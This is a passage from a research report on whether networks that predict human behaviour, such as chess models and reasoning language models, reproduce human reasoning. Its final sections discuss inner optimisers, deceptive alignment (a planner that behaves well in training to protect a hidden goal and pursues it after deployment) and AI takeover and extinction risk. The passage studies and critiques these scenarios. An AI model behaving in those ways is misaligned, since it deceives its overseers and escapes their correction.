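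Motivation may partly explain the human result, since keener participants would persist longer and solve more puzzles, and the data don't identify who made each attempt. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models. The estimates for intuitive reasoning were in the same direction as those for ARC. In relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, although each model made only five to eight errors.

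### Predicting a time and spending it

The main weakness of timing evidence is that a network can learn to output a thinking time as one more label, without itself taking that long. *ChessMimic*, a system that predicts how people play online blitz, has separate networks for the move, the thinking time and the result of the game. Its predicted times have a correlation of 0.41 with real ones, but the move network isn't used to produce them. The time network takes no longer to predict 40 seconds of thinking than to predict two. An accurate prediction shows that the network has learned when people hesitate, which it could do from the position and the clock without learning what they are considering. Centaur's reaction times, which are derived from its predicted choices, are not evidence of its own processing either.

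The amount of computation a predictor uses is better evidence, provided that nobody set it to match people. Allie searches longer on moves where it predicts a person would think longer, but only because its designers tied the search to its predicted times. Reasoning models are more informative because each token in a trace takes another pass through the network, and the training that rewarded correct answers did not reward human-like timing. But a model may keep writing long after it has reached an answer, and then the length of its trace is a poor measure of how much reasoning the problem required.

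### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Vankov and colleagues tested this by varying how much GPT-OSS-120B wrote, from no trace to a long one. Accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. Part of the test was weak, because Hu and Wang found that the model's effort setting hardly alters trace length in arithmetic and seems to act mainly as an upper limit. Removing the trace altogether is a much stronger test, and the result indicates that the model can solve most of these problems without writing anything down, so the usual length of its trace can't be the amount of work they require. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and reflect a problem's complexity. They argue that the match with human times is a regularity that needs explaining, but they don't claim that people and models use the same algorithm.

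Written reasoning matters more in some other tasks. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and language models gather evidence and draw a conclusion from it, and found that extended reasoning was what mainly separated strong models from weak ones. But even hard problems may not require one long trace. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), a model proved 34.8% of a set of formal theorems with a full trace and one attempt at each. When it skipped the trace and made several attempts, it proved 36.4% with about a quarter as many tokens. Making several attempts works for proofs because a computer can check which one succeeded.

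A trace can also help a model reach the answer without describing how it got there. Arthur cites research in which meaningless filler text worked as well as written reasoning on some tasks, presumably because the extra tokens gave the model more computation, regardless of their content. Showing that a model needs its trace therefore does not show that the trace describes its reasoning accurately.

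A researcher could edit a model's written explanation of a person's mistake to test whether the model's prediction depends on it. Suppose a language model is predicting a pupil's answer to 503 − 278. It writes that the pupil changes the zero to 9 but doesn't borrow from the 5, then predicts 325. The researcher replaces that explanation with one saying that the pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, and lets the model continue. If the prediction changes to 375, the model is using the written explanation. If it stays at 325, the model probably chose the answer some other way. The test can show that the model follows its own description of the pupil, but not that the pupil follows the same steps.

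### Predicting errors under a new time limit

A stronger test would change how long people have to answer and check whether the model predicts their new mistakes without further fitting. The drift-diffusion model can make such predictions because it uses the same boundary for errors and times. If the careful person in the first table has to answer the easy problem three times as fast, the model predicts that errors will rise from 12% to about 27%. A network trained with times as labels has no built-in connection between errors and times, and would have to have learned one from examples.

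The time limit has to be one that the predictor has not seen. Otter and other recent chess models receive the clock as an input and learn from games played under the same limits they are tested on, so their success could come from having seen many hurried players. Lichess has the data for a fairer test, in which researchers could train a model only on slower games and then have it predict moves in one-minute games. They should score it on how well it predicts which blunders people make, since almost any model could guess that people will blunder more. The result is hard to predict, because the four-in-a-row players who were given more time planned deeper but played no better.

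Wang proposes a similar experiment for reasoning models, in which a model attempts the same problem repeatedly under random token limits and must answer when it reaches the limit. The later part of the trace is useful if accuracy rises with the limit, but not if accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing. To compare the models with people, researchers would also have to give people deadlines on the same problems and check whether they give the same wrong answers.

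A deadline may affect a model and a person differently, though. Cutting a model's reasoning trace short removes its last steps, while a person in a hurry might take every step but do each one less carefully. Prystawski and Goodman, in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, investigate whether people trade speed for accuracy within single steps of reasoning. Anyone who claims that a model reproduces human reasoning should therefore predict, before the test, whether a deadline will cause missing steps or less careful ones, and which mistakes will follow.

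## Same predictions, different processes: what a predictor's success shows about its workings

Two methods of written subtraction can lead to the same mistakes. In both borrowing and an older method called equal additions, the pupil starts by adding ten to a top digit that is too small. A pupil who borrows then takes one from the next digit on the top line, while a pupil who uses equal additions adds one to the next digit on the bottom line. If both pupils always forget this second step, they will both answer 335 to 503 − 278, and they will agree on every other problem. A program that subtracts each column separately, and adds ten whenever the result is negative, would predict both pupils perfectly.

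The pupils and the program are behaviourally equivalent, which means that they give the same outputs with the same probabilities on a stated range of inputs. Algorithmic fidelity also requires the predictor to reach its predictions by the same kind of steps as the agent. The difference matters when a teacher tries to help, because a reminder to take one from the top line would correct the pupil who borrows but confuse the other, and the teacher could not learn this from the program.

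In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system works out and why, the algorithmic level covers its steps, and the implementational level covers the physical machinery. Correct predictions show that a model matches what an agent works out, including its mistakes, but not whether the model uses the same steps as the agent.

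In research on simulated survey respondents, Lisa Argyle and colleagues use "algorithmic fidelity" differently, to mean how well a language model reproduces the patterns of attitudes in different groups of people. That is a match between outputs, so in this report it would count towards behavioural equivalence.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour without thinking. It stores every possible one-hour conversation in which one side sounds like a sensible person. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and sends the next line. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

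*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Prediction doesn't require settling this dispute. A table of everything a person would say in an hour would predict that person perfectly for that hour without containing any of their reasoning.

Block's argument requires only that the table be logically possible. Shieber (2006) argues that, under weak assumptions about what anyone could build, passing such a test is statistical proof of intelligence, though not logical proof. His *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (2014) works out how long a conversation a memorising machine could sustain, given the size of its memory and how densely it stores information.

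### Why a procedure beats a table

A chess player who considers 30 moves and 30 replies to each must evaluate about 900 positions. The same procedure works in any position, whereas a look-up table needs an entry for every position that might come up. Suppose the rules of chess and this two-move look-ahead fit into a program of 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. Naming one move out of 30 takes about 5 bits, so a table of the program's choices is larger than the program after 16,000 positions, even without counting the space for the positions themselves. The program is slower, however, because it makes 900 evaluations where the table needs one look-up.

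Real chess games soon reach positions that a lookup table does not contain. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) collected about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games. Only 14.7% of the positions in a new sample of games were among them, mostly from the first few moves. A table of all 530 million would not have covered the other 85%.

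Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to predict Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move in those positions, 15.3 billion in all. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles without searching, although only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in its training data. Its 270 million parameters, even at 32 bits each, could store only about a twelfth of the evaluations as a plain list, so the network must have found regularities in them.

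Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't explain these results, which seems right. They also suggest that the network has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based method, but this doesn't follow. Stockfish examines one position after another until its time runs out, while the network does the same fixed amount of calculation for every move. The network could approximate the results of Stockfish's search by a different method.

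The same is true of networks that predict people. Limited memory and varied tests favour a procedure over a lookup table, but specifically a procedure that needs little computation from the predictor. A person can keep only a few positions in mind and examines them one at a time. A network processes the whole board at once but has a fixed number of layers, so checking hundreds of patterns side by side may be easier for it than following one line of play for six moves. Sometimes the agent's own steps will be the most compact way to generate its mistakes, and then training might well find them. In the subtraction example, though, the program that predicts both pupils is simpler than either pupil's method.

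### Look-ahead inside Leela

To find out which procedure a network has learned, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Activation patching tests whether the output depends on a particular group of them:

1. Run the network on a position and record the probability it gives to the best move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece missing, and save the activations.
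3. Run it on the original position again, but replace one group of activations with the saved ones.

If the probability of the best move drops sharply, that group carried information the choice depended on.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied this method to a Leela network running without its usual tree search. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each solution has at least three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. To avoid detecting simple rules of thumb, they altered the positions in ways that changed the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak one's.

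Patching layer 10 at the square where the follow-up would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. As expected, patching also had large effects at the square that differed in the altered position and the square where the first move lands. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carried information from the follow-up move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Deleting just this connection lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

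Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information out of activations. It identified the follow-up's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. But a probe can also succeed because the later moves are easy to guess from the board, and a comparison with random weights does not rule that out. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) used a stricter comparison on a network that draws its chosen move as a picture. That network's activations predicted the next two moves better than a description of the board that included the correct first move.

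The evidence from Leela is strong for the puzzles tested, but those puzzles were not typical positions. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, compared with 47% before the selection. The reply usually captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

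Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that question with 609 puzzles that each had two roughly equal lines. Disturbing the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it compared the two. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, counting both sides' moves, although the seventh was faint. The same attention head handled near and distant moves when their landing squares formed a similar pattern. Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

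### Finding the winning move and playing another

Even a network that looks ahead may not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the same Leela network's output step to its activations after each layer to see which move it would output if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different move.

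Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. Patching produced the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The trouble came later in the network, where the last layers gave more weight to safety than the earlier ones did. Sacrifices featured in 87.3% of the winning lines, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles.

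To test whether this preference caused the errors, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations near the end of the network to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its choices. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. The search whose choices the network learns to copy would have put 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, so the training method did not cause the errors. Caution presumably helps the network in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it is wrong.

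Someone who had found only the look-ahead would have expected the network to solve these puzzles. To predict its mistakes, they would also have needed to know about its preference for safety.

### Networks trained on human moves

None of this shows that predictors of human behaviour look ahead. The Leela network learned from the output of tree searches by an earlier Leela, so every position in its training data came with the results of looking ahead. Maia learned from human moves, which reflect some look-ahead but also habit, oversight and haste. A network might predict those moves well while looking ahead much less than Leela does.

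Monroe and colleagues examined Maia-3 with a transcoder, a second network that imitates the first one's internal calculations using features that are easier to interpret. The transcoder produced 8,192 features, many of which respond to familiar tactics, such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others. These features respond most strongly on the squares involved. A network trained on human moves can therefore represent concepts that chess players use, but this does not show that players use those concepts in the same way. Nor does it show that the network works through a sequence of moves, because it could recognise a fork from the positions of the pieces alone. Monroe and colleagues call these findings preliminary and leave the study of planning to later work.

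Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of the 128 attention heads in a smaller, eight-layer Maia-3 in turn and measured how much the score of a given move changed. He did this at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500. At higher settings, the heads that mattered most were in later layers. The average shifted 0.88 layers later for knight forks and a little over half a layer later for forks by other pieces.

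Later layers do not correspond to later moves in the game, which weakens the link Litman draws between this shift and the finding that stronger people plan further ahead. The shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves, and it also occurred for quiet moves and blunders. For knight forks, the later heads seem to do specialised work, such as picking out squares from which a knight could attack two pieces.

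The most direct evidence about mistakes comes from Jiao and colleagues, who found that Maia-2 keeps its chess knowledge at low rating settings. They used positions in which it predicts a blunder at low settings and the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under threat, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy was almost the same at every setting. They then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, with a separate version for each type of fact. On new positions, the share of best moves at settings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A final layer trained only on activations from the highest setting reached 80.0%.

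Beginners often leave a piece to be captured because they haven't noticed the threat. Maia-2 can predict the same blunder while its activations clearly encode the threat. If the beginner overlooked it, the network has predicted the mistake without reproducing its cause. But people sometimes see a threat and misjudge it, and a probe of a beginner's brain might also detect a signal of the threat that never affects the move.

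In an earlier test of Maia-2, Tang and colleagues found that its internal evaluation of the whole position did vary with the rating setting. The two results are compatible if low settings preserve the model's information about the current board but change how the model evaluates it. Jiao and colleagues did not test concepts that depend on several future moves, so a low setting might still reduce look-ahead.

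### Tests that separate processes

Two processes that give the same answers on familiar cases may differ on well-chosen new ones, as two of the subtraction bugs did when one digit changed. In chess, one could create such cases by changing the rules or the starting position.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) took a network trained to copy Stockfish's choices in standard chess and tested it on two variants, Chess960 and Horde. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. Each tournament had six players: the network and five weakened versions of Stockfish or of a related engine that can play Horde.

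| Game | Legal moves | Place in tournament | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 1178 |

The network almost always made legal moves, so what it had learned about how the pieces move carried over to strange positions. Its strategy carried over less well. In Chess960 it fell behind programs that search, but it stayed competitive with the people and bots on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and so play less well when the pieces are shuffled.

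Researchers could run a similar test on a predictor of people by having Maia-3 predict human moves in Chess960 without further training. Its accuracy might drop because it had relied on familiar patterns, or because people are less predictable in unfamiliar positions. Training a second network on Chess960 games would show how predictable people's moves are in that game. Researchers could also test Maia-3 with a new time limit, as in the previous section.

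The invented position from the first section can be used to test for a particular mistake. In that position, 55% of players capture a piece with move C and overlook the reply that refutes it. Researchers could remove the piece that makes this reply possible, without changing how the position looks one move ahead, so that move C becomes good. Players who never saw the reply should choose C about as often as before, while players who saw it should switch to C. A model of what players see should predict the first reaction at low rating settings and the second at high ones.

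Patching could then show whether the network's prediction for low-rated players depends on the replying piece. If it does, but real players at that level ignore the piece, the network is using information that they don't use. It might recognise the trap and estimate how many people fall into it. Researchers can't patch a player's brain, but they could use eye tracking, as in the four-in-a-row study, to check whether the player looked at the piece.

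## Whether learning to predict people produces a planner inside the predictor

Developers train a language model to predict what people write, but they do not choose how it makes those predictions. Some AI safety researchers expect this training to produce an inner optimiser, a part of the trained system that searches for actions or outputs that serve some objective. That objective might differ from the one the developers intended.

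Applied to human mistakes, the argument has six steps:

1. Training rewards accurate predictions of what people do.
2. People's mistakes are partly regular, so a model that anticipates them predicts better.
3. A person's goal is not enough to work out which mistakes they will make.
4. Running something like the person's reasoning is enough, and training finds this way of predicting.
5. That reasoning includes planning.
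6. The predictor therefore contains a planner.

Step 1 describes how developers train the models. Step 3 is partly mathematical, since the noisy-rational formula can't make a worse action more likely than a better one. Steps 2, 4 and 5 are empirical, and step 6 follows if they are true.

A predictor might need to plan even if people never made mistakes. To predict that a strong chess player will force checkmate, it helps to find the checkmate. Mistakes mainly affect what kind of planner would be useful, because one that always finds the checkmate would predict beginners badly.

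### Whether predicting a planner takes planning

IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* quotes an early version of the claim from notes by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor. According to the notes, any system able to predict a person in a room must be using "some kind of consequentialist machinery internally". A consequentialist here is an agent that chooses actions for their results.

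Taylor gave a reason for this in the discussion under her notes, paraphrasing the researcher Nate Soares. A predictor might infer the person's goal and then use its own planning ability to find what they would do, because simulating the person physically would take far too much computation.

A commenter answered that an approximate model learned from data might be enough. Such a model could predict most of the commenter's own behaviour while being far simpler than a brain. On this view, a predictor does not need built-in planning to predict planners, just as it does not need built-in weather to predict the weather.

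Taylor thought that whether a predictor learns to plan depends on how long the person it predicts spends thinking. Pattern recognition might be enough to predict the result of a minute's thought. But to predict the result of two weeks' work on a hard problem, the predictor would also have to break the problem into parts and decide which to pursue. So it would have to plan at least as well as the person, though perhaps by different steps.

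The two sides moved closer together, and both accepted that a network could learn to plan without anyone understanding how. They still disagreed over whether people must understand planning to build a safe predictor of planners. Taylor added that she was not completely convinced by the argument she was defending. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, mostly agreed that good predictors of people depend on something consequentialist, but rejected the conclusions others drew about how to do safety research.

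Chess networks have since provided evidence for both sides. A single pass through a network can solve puzzles that take people much longer than a glance, so a fixed amount of calculation can do more than one might have expected. But at least one of these networks seems to solve them partly by looking ahead.

### Why training might favour search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training would produce an inner optimiser. Its short passage on modelling humans makes two claims. The first is that people often optimise, so a system that can reason about people can reason about optimisation, and could reuse that ability to pursue its own objective. The second is that predicting people might require "a process similar to human judgment, complete with internal motives". In an online discussion of the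 paper, one participant objected that the passage conflates these claims, and called the argument speculative. A system that uses planning as a tool for predicting people need not have human-like motives, while one that has become a human-like reasoner would.

The paper also gives a more general reason to expect search, using a simple model. Training is supposed to maximise

(P − f(x)) / N + x

where P is the total optimisation that training can supply, measured in bits, with each bit halving the remaining possibilities. N is the number of situations, each needing completely different behaviour. The trained system does x bits of search for itself in each situation, and building that ability uses up f(x) of the training. Whatever training is left goes into fixed rules, and has to be divided among all N situations.

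Suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x².

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation with rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search contributes almost nothing with ten situations and everything with a thousand. Language models seem to belong near the bottom of the table because human writing is extremely varied, although people carry the same habits from one situation to another. A single rule about what beginners overlook can therefore help in millions of chess positions. The model behind the table also assumes that more optimisation always improves performance, but it can make predictions of people worse, as too much search did with chess moves.

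Training might also fail to produce a planner even if one would predict well. It changes a network in small steps that improve its predictions. A planner must generate possible actions, predict their results and compare them, and a network with only some of these abilities may predict no better than one with none. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability.

### Predicting a writer can be harder than writing

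In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that predicting human text is harder than being the human who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their prime factors. Its author can pick 43 and 47 and multiply them to get 2,021. A language model reads 2,021 first, so it has to find the factors to predict what comes next, which is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. An author may also spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict with a limited number of steps per word.

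Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. People make them without trying, but a predictor has to know which ones they will make. An actress who can guess someone's mistakes and perform them is not necessarily as error-prone as that person. He concludes that it would be surprising if language models ended up thinking like humans. His argument therefore suggests that good predictors become very capable, but probably not by running a person's reasoning.

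One commenter objected that the difficulty of perfect prediction is little evidence of what a system with limited computation will learn. The commenter thought such a system would waste effort trying to predict random errors, but that the simplest way to predict systematic errors would often be to emulate the process that produced them, as step 4 requires. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the idea that models trained on human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it.

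Christiano made a similar point about difficulty, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players see an encrypted copy of their opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games by choosing moves at random. A language model's training task also has no limit to its difficulty, and a model can improve at it for a long time without solving the hardest parts.

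In an earlier reply (8 April 2023) to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Christiano accepted that language models are predictors and may think very differently from people. But he pointed out that the loss, the score that training minimises, does not determine whether a model does its most useful thinking before it predicts what a person would write, or does that thinking by predicting a person's reasoning. For example, a model asked how a news story will end might work out the ending and then predict that the article reports it. Or it might predict what a person would write while thinking the story through, and get the ending from those predicted sentences.

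Christiano suggested comparing how well a model does when it predicts a person's step-by-step reasoning with how well it does when it predicts the outcome directly. If it does better by predicting the reasoning, then a significant part of its ability comes from copying steps that people take. He expected each method to be better in some ways, since a model also knows things about news stories that people don't.

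The gamble experiments are a rough version of this test. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions followed expected value much more closely when it wrote out its reasoning, so it seems to have done much of the calculation in the written steps. But the people it was predicting followed expected value much less closely, so those steps were not theirs. GPT-4 Turbo had also been trained further after learning to imitate text, so the result is weaker evidence about imitation alone.

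### Three things a predictor might contain

If a predictor contains a planner, the predictor's mistakes depend on the kind of planner. In the invented chess position from the first section, A is the best move, but most players choose C. That move captures a piece but loses to a reply they overlook.

| What the predictor contains | Its prediction | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of human-like reasoning, with human limits | C, because the copy also overlooks the reply | Wrong wherever its limits differ from the person's |
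| A stronger planner that infers the person's goal and plans for it | A, because it finds the reply | Makes people too competent, and plans for the wrong goal if it misreads theirs |
| A system that plans how to predict | C, if it spends enough calculation on how people handle such positions | Wrong where accuracy takes a lot of calculation or training rarely tested it |

An accurate copy of human reasoning would plan about as well as the people it copied, although it might run much faster. When the position changes, its mistakes should also change as people's do.

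A stronger planner would make the same kind of error as the language models that assume people are too rational. Misreading the goal is more dangerous. Suppose a predictor has to continue an employee's plan for cutting a company's costs. If it takes the goal to be lower reported costs, it might produce an excellent plan for hiding costs. The same actions could have served both goals throughout training, so training would not have corrected the misreading. Taylor warned about such systems, which plan well but are mediocre at inferring what people want.

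However, overestimating people's competence is not a reliable sign of a stronger planner. A planner that also had information about people's limits could find the best move and still predict C, just as Maia-2 predicts beginners' blunders even though its activations encode the threat.

A system that plans how to predict would choose which calculations to run based on what makes its predictions accurate, instead of what achieves the person's goal. Its errors would depend on where extra calculation improves its accuracy rather than on what people find difficult. For example, it might ignore a trap that was rare in training, even if every beginner falls for it. Taylor also described a worse case, in which the system has some other objective and predicts accurately only when doing so serves that objective. Tests of accuracy would not reveal this until inaccurate predictions served that objective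 better.

### The case that imitation is probably safe

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, accept that some kinds of AI could cause human extinction but argue that systems trained to imitate people very probably would not. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had that control. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person. Advanced training should remove such an obvious difference, so anyone who expects the difference to remain needs a careful argument.

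Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments, four of which concern planners inside the predictor. One argument, which they trace to David Krueger in 2019, is that "achieve X" is a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so training might find the simpler rule and produce a planner with no human limits. They reply that a predictor has to fit all the data, and that even very careful human effort looks nothing like a plan to take over the world for the sake of X.

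Systematic errors strengthen this reply. One predictor might give the losing capture its true share of 55%, while another that predicts good play gives it 5%. If both divide the rest among the other moves in the same proportions, players' choices over ten such positions would typically be about 18,000 times more probable under the first predictor. Human mistakes in the training data are therefore strong evidence against a planner that ignores human limits, though not against one that accounts for them.

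In an online discussion, Krueger called a similar reply "a very good argument", but worried that a network might suddenly learn to plan and only later learn the limits of human planning, leaving a dangerous period in between. Researchers could look for this by testing versions of a network saved at different points in its training. If Krueger is right, some of them should overestimate how competently people act.

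In a 2023 post, Yudkowsky argues that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and that such planning will reveal the advantages of taking control. Cohen and Hutter answer that human planning is "a bit lazy", and that simulating it does not require planning that would use every available resource. They also point out that a planning component only produces a plan. If it works out which emails would get a factory built, something must still send them.

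That second point is less reassuring when developers connect a model to an email account and have it imitate an office worker, because the system then actually sends the emails. Safety would depend on whether the plan is one a person would make, for the goal the person really has.

A third argument concerns systems that plan how to predict. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a very good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to, and that the component making these decisions might seek control of the world to improve its accuracy. Cohen and Hutter reply that making one accurate prediction is a short-term goal. During training, the component's choices visibly affect only the calculation for that prediction. Training therefore gives it no reason to represent those choices as affecting anything else, and a representation that included the outside world would be more complicated without fitting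 its experience any better.

The last argument is that an inner planner might predict people well during training only to protect its own goal, then pursue that goal once people start using the system. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Their examples involve reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. Cohen and Hutter doubt that the argument carries over to imitation. They argue that another part of the network would work out what a person would do, and the planner would only approve its answers. Training should then replace the planner with something simpler that always approves. They say their argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

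### How well the steps hold up

Step 1 is true of training on human text, and the evidence for step 2 is strong in areas as different as chess and subtraction. But serious blunders are rare, so a predictor may gain little from anticipating them.

Step 3 is true if the only alternative to modelling an agent's reasoning is to model its goal and add noise. But a predictor can also learn what mistakes people make by observing them, as Laidlaw and Dragan's model of Overcooked players did.

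Step 4 is the weakest. The subtraction programs show that running a faulty procedure can reproduce a pupil's wrong answers, but not that a predictor has to work this way. A neural network predicted four-in-a-row players' moves better than a model of their search did, and a formula based on eye movements predicted forgotten steps without simulating memory. But the network's success does not show that it avoids human-like reasoning.

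Whether step 5 holds depends on the behaviour being predicted. A predictor needs no planner to anticipate that someone will leave the original on a photocopier, because that error doesn't come from bad planning. An engineer's design or a scientist's proof comes from long planning, and surface cues are less likely to predict its contents. The argument is therefore most convincing for long, deliberate work, where much of the behaviour to be predicted is competent. Mistakes add little to the case that the predictor contains a planner, but they help determine what strength of planner would fit the data.

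Even if all of this holds, step 6 shows only that the predictor contains a planner, not that the planner controls its outputs. The subtraction program BUGGY contains a correct procedure, but that procedure does not determine its answers when it simulates a pupil with a bug. A predictor could likewise use planning to work out what someone will do without pursuing any goal beyond the prediction.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

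Developers now usually train language models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people prefer or that solve a problem. *janus simulators* relays a description of ChatGPT as a text predictor that plays one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. On that description, the model is still predicting someone, but reinforcement learning no longer rewards it for matching what a real person wrote.

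When the reward depends on success, a system learns to avoid human mistakes rather than predict them, and those mistakes no longer count as evidence against a planner without human limits. An imitator has to learn even the human quirks that are useless for the task, while a system rewarded for results can ignore them. This fits the finding that assistants behave less like people than their base models do.

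Rewarding a system for completing long and varied tasks favours planning directly, whether or not predicting people had already produced it, so the argument from prediction is less necessary. Imitation probably makes planning easier to learn through reinforcement learning, because a model that can write out a person's plan already has many of the abilities that planning requires. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen whichever written steps lead to success, including steps that no person would take.

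Cohen and Hutter do not extend their reassurance about imitators to such systems. They see a serious extinction risk in agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Part of their case for imitators also stops applying when a model learns by acting. In human text, the next word is whatever the author wrote, regardless of what the model predicted, but a model that acts changes what it encounters next and what reward it receives. A component that represented its choices as affecting only the current calculation would leave out those effects, which are useful to represent.

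How far a system moves from human behaviour depends on its training. In Diplomacy, an anchor policy kept Diplodocus from drifting as far as agents trained without one. Researchers with access to a language model from before and after reinforcement learning could measure its drift by having both versions predict the same human decisions. If the later version predicts fewer mistakes, they could examine its activations to see whether it has lost the information about human limits or still has it but no longer uses it.
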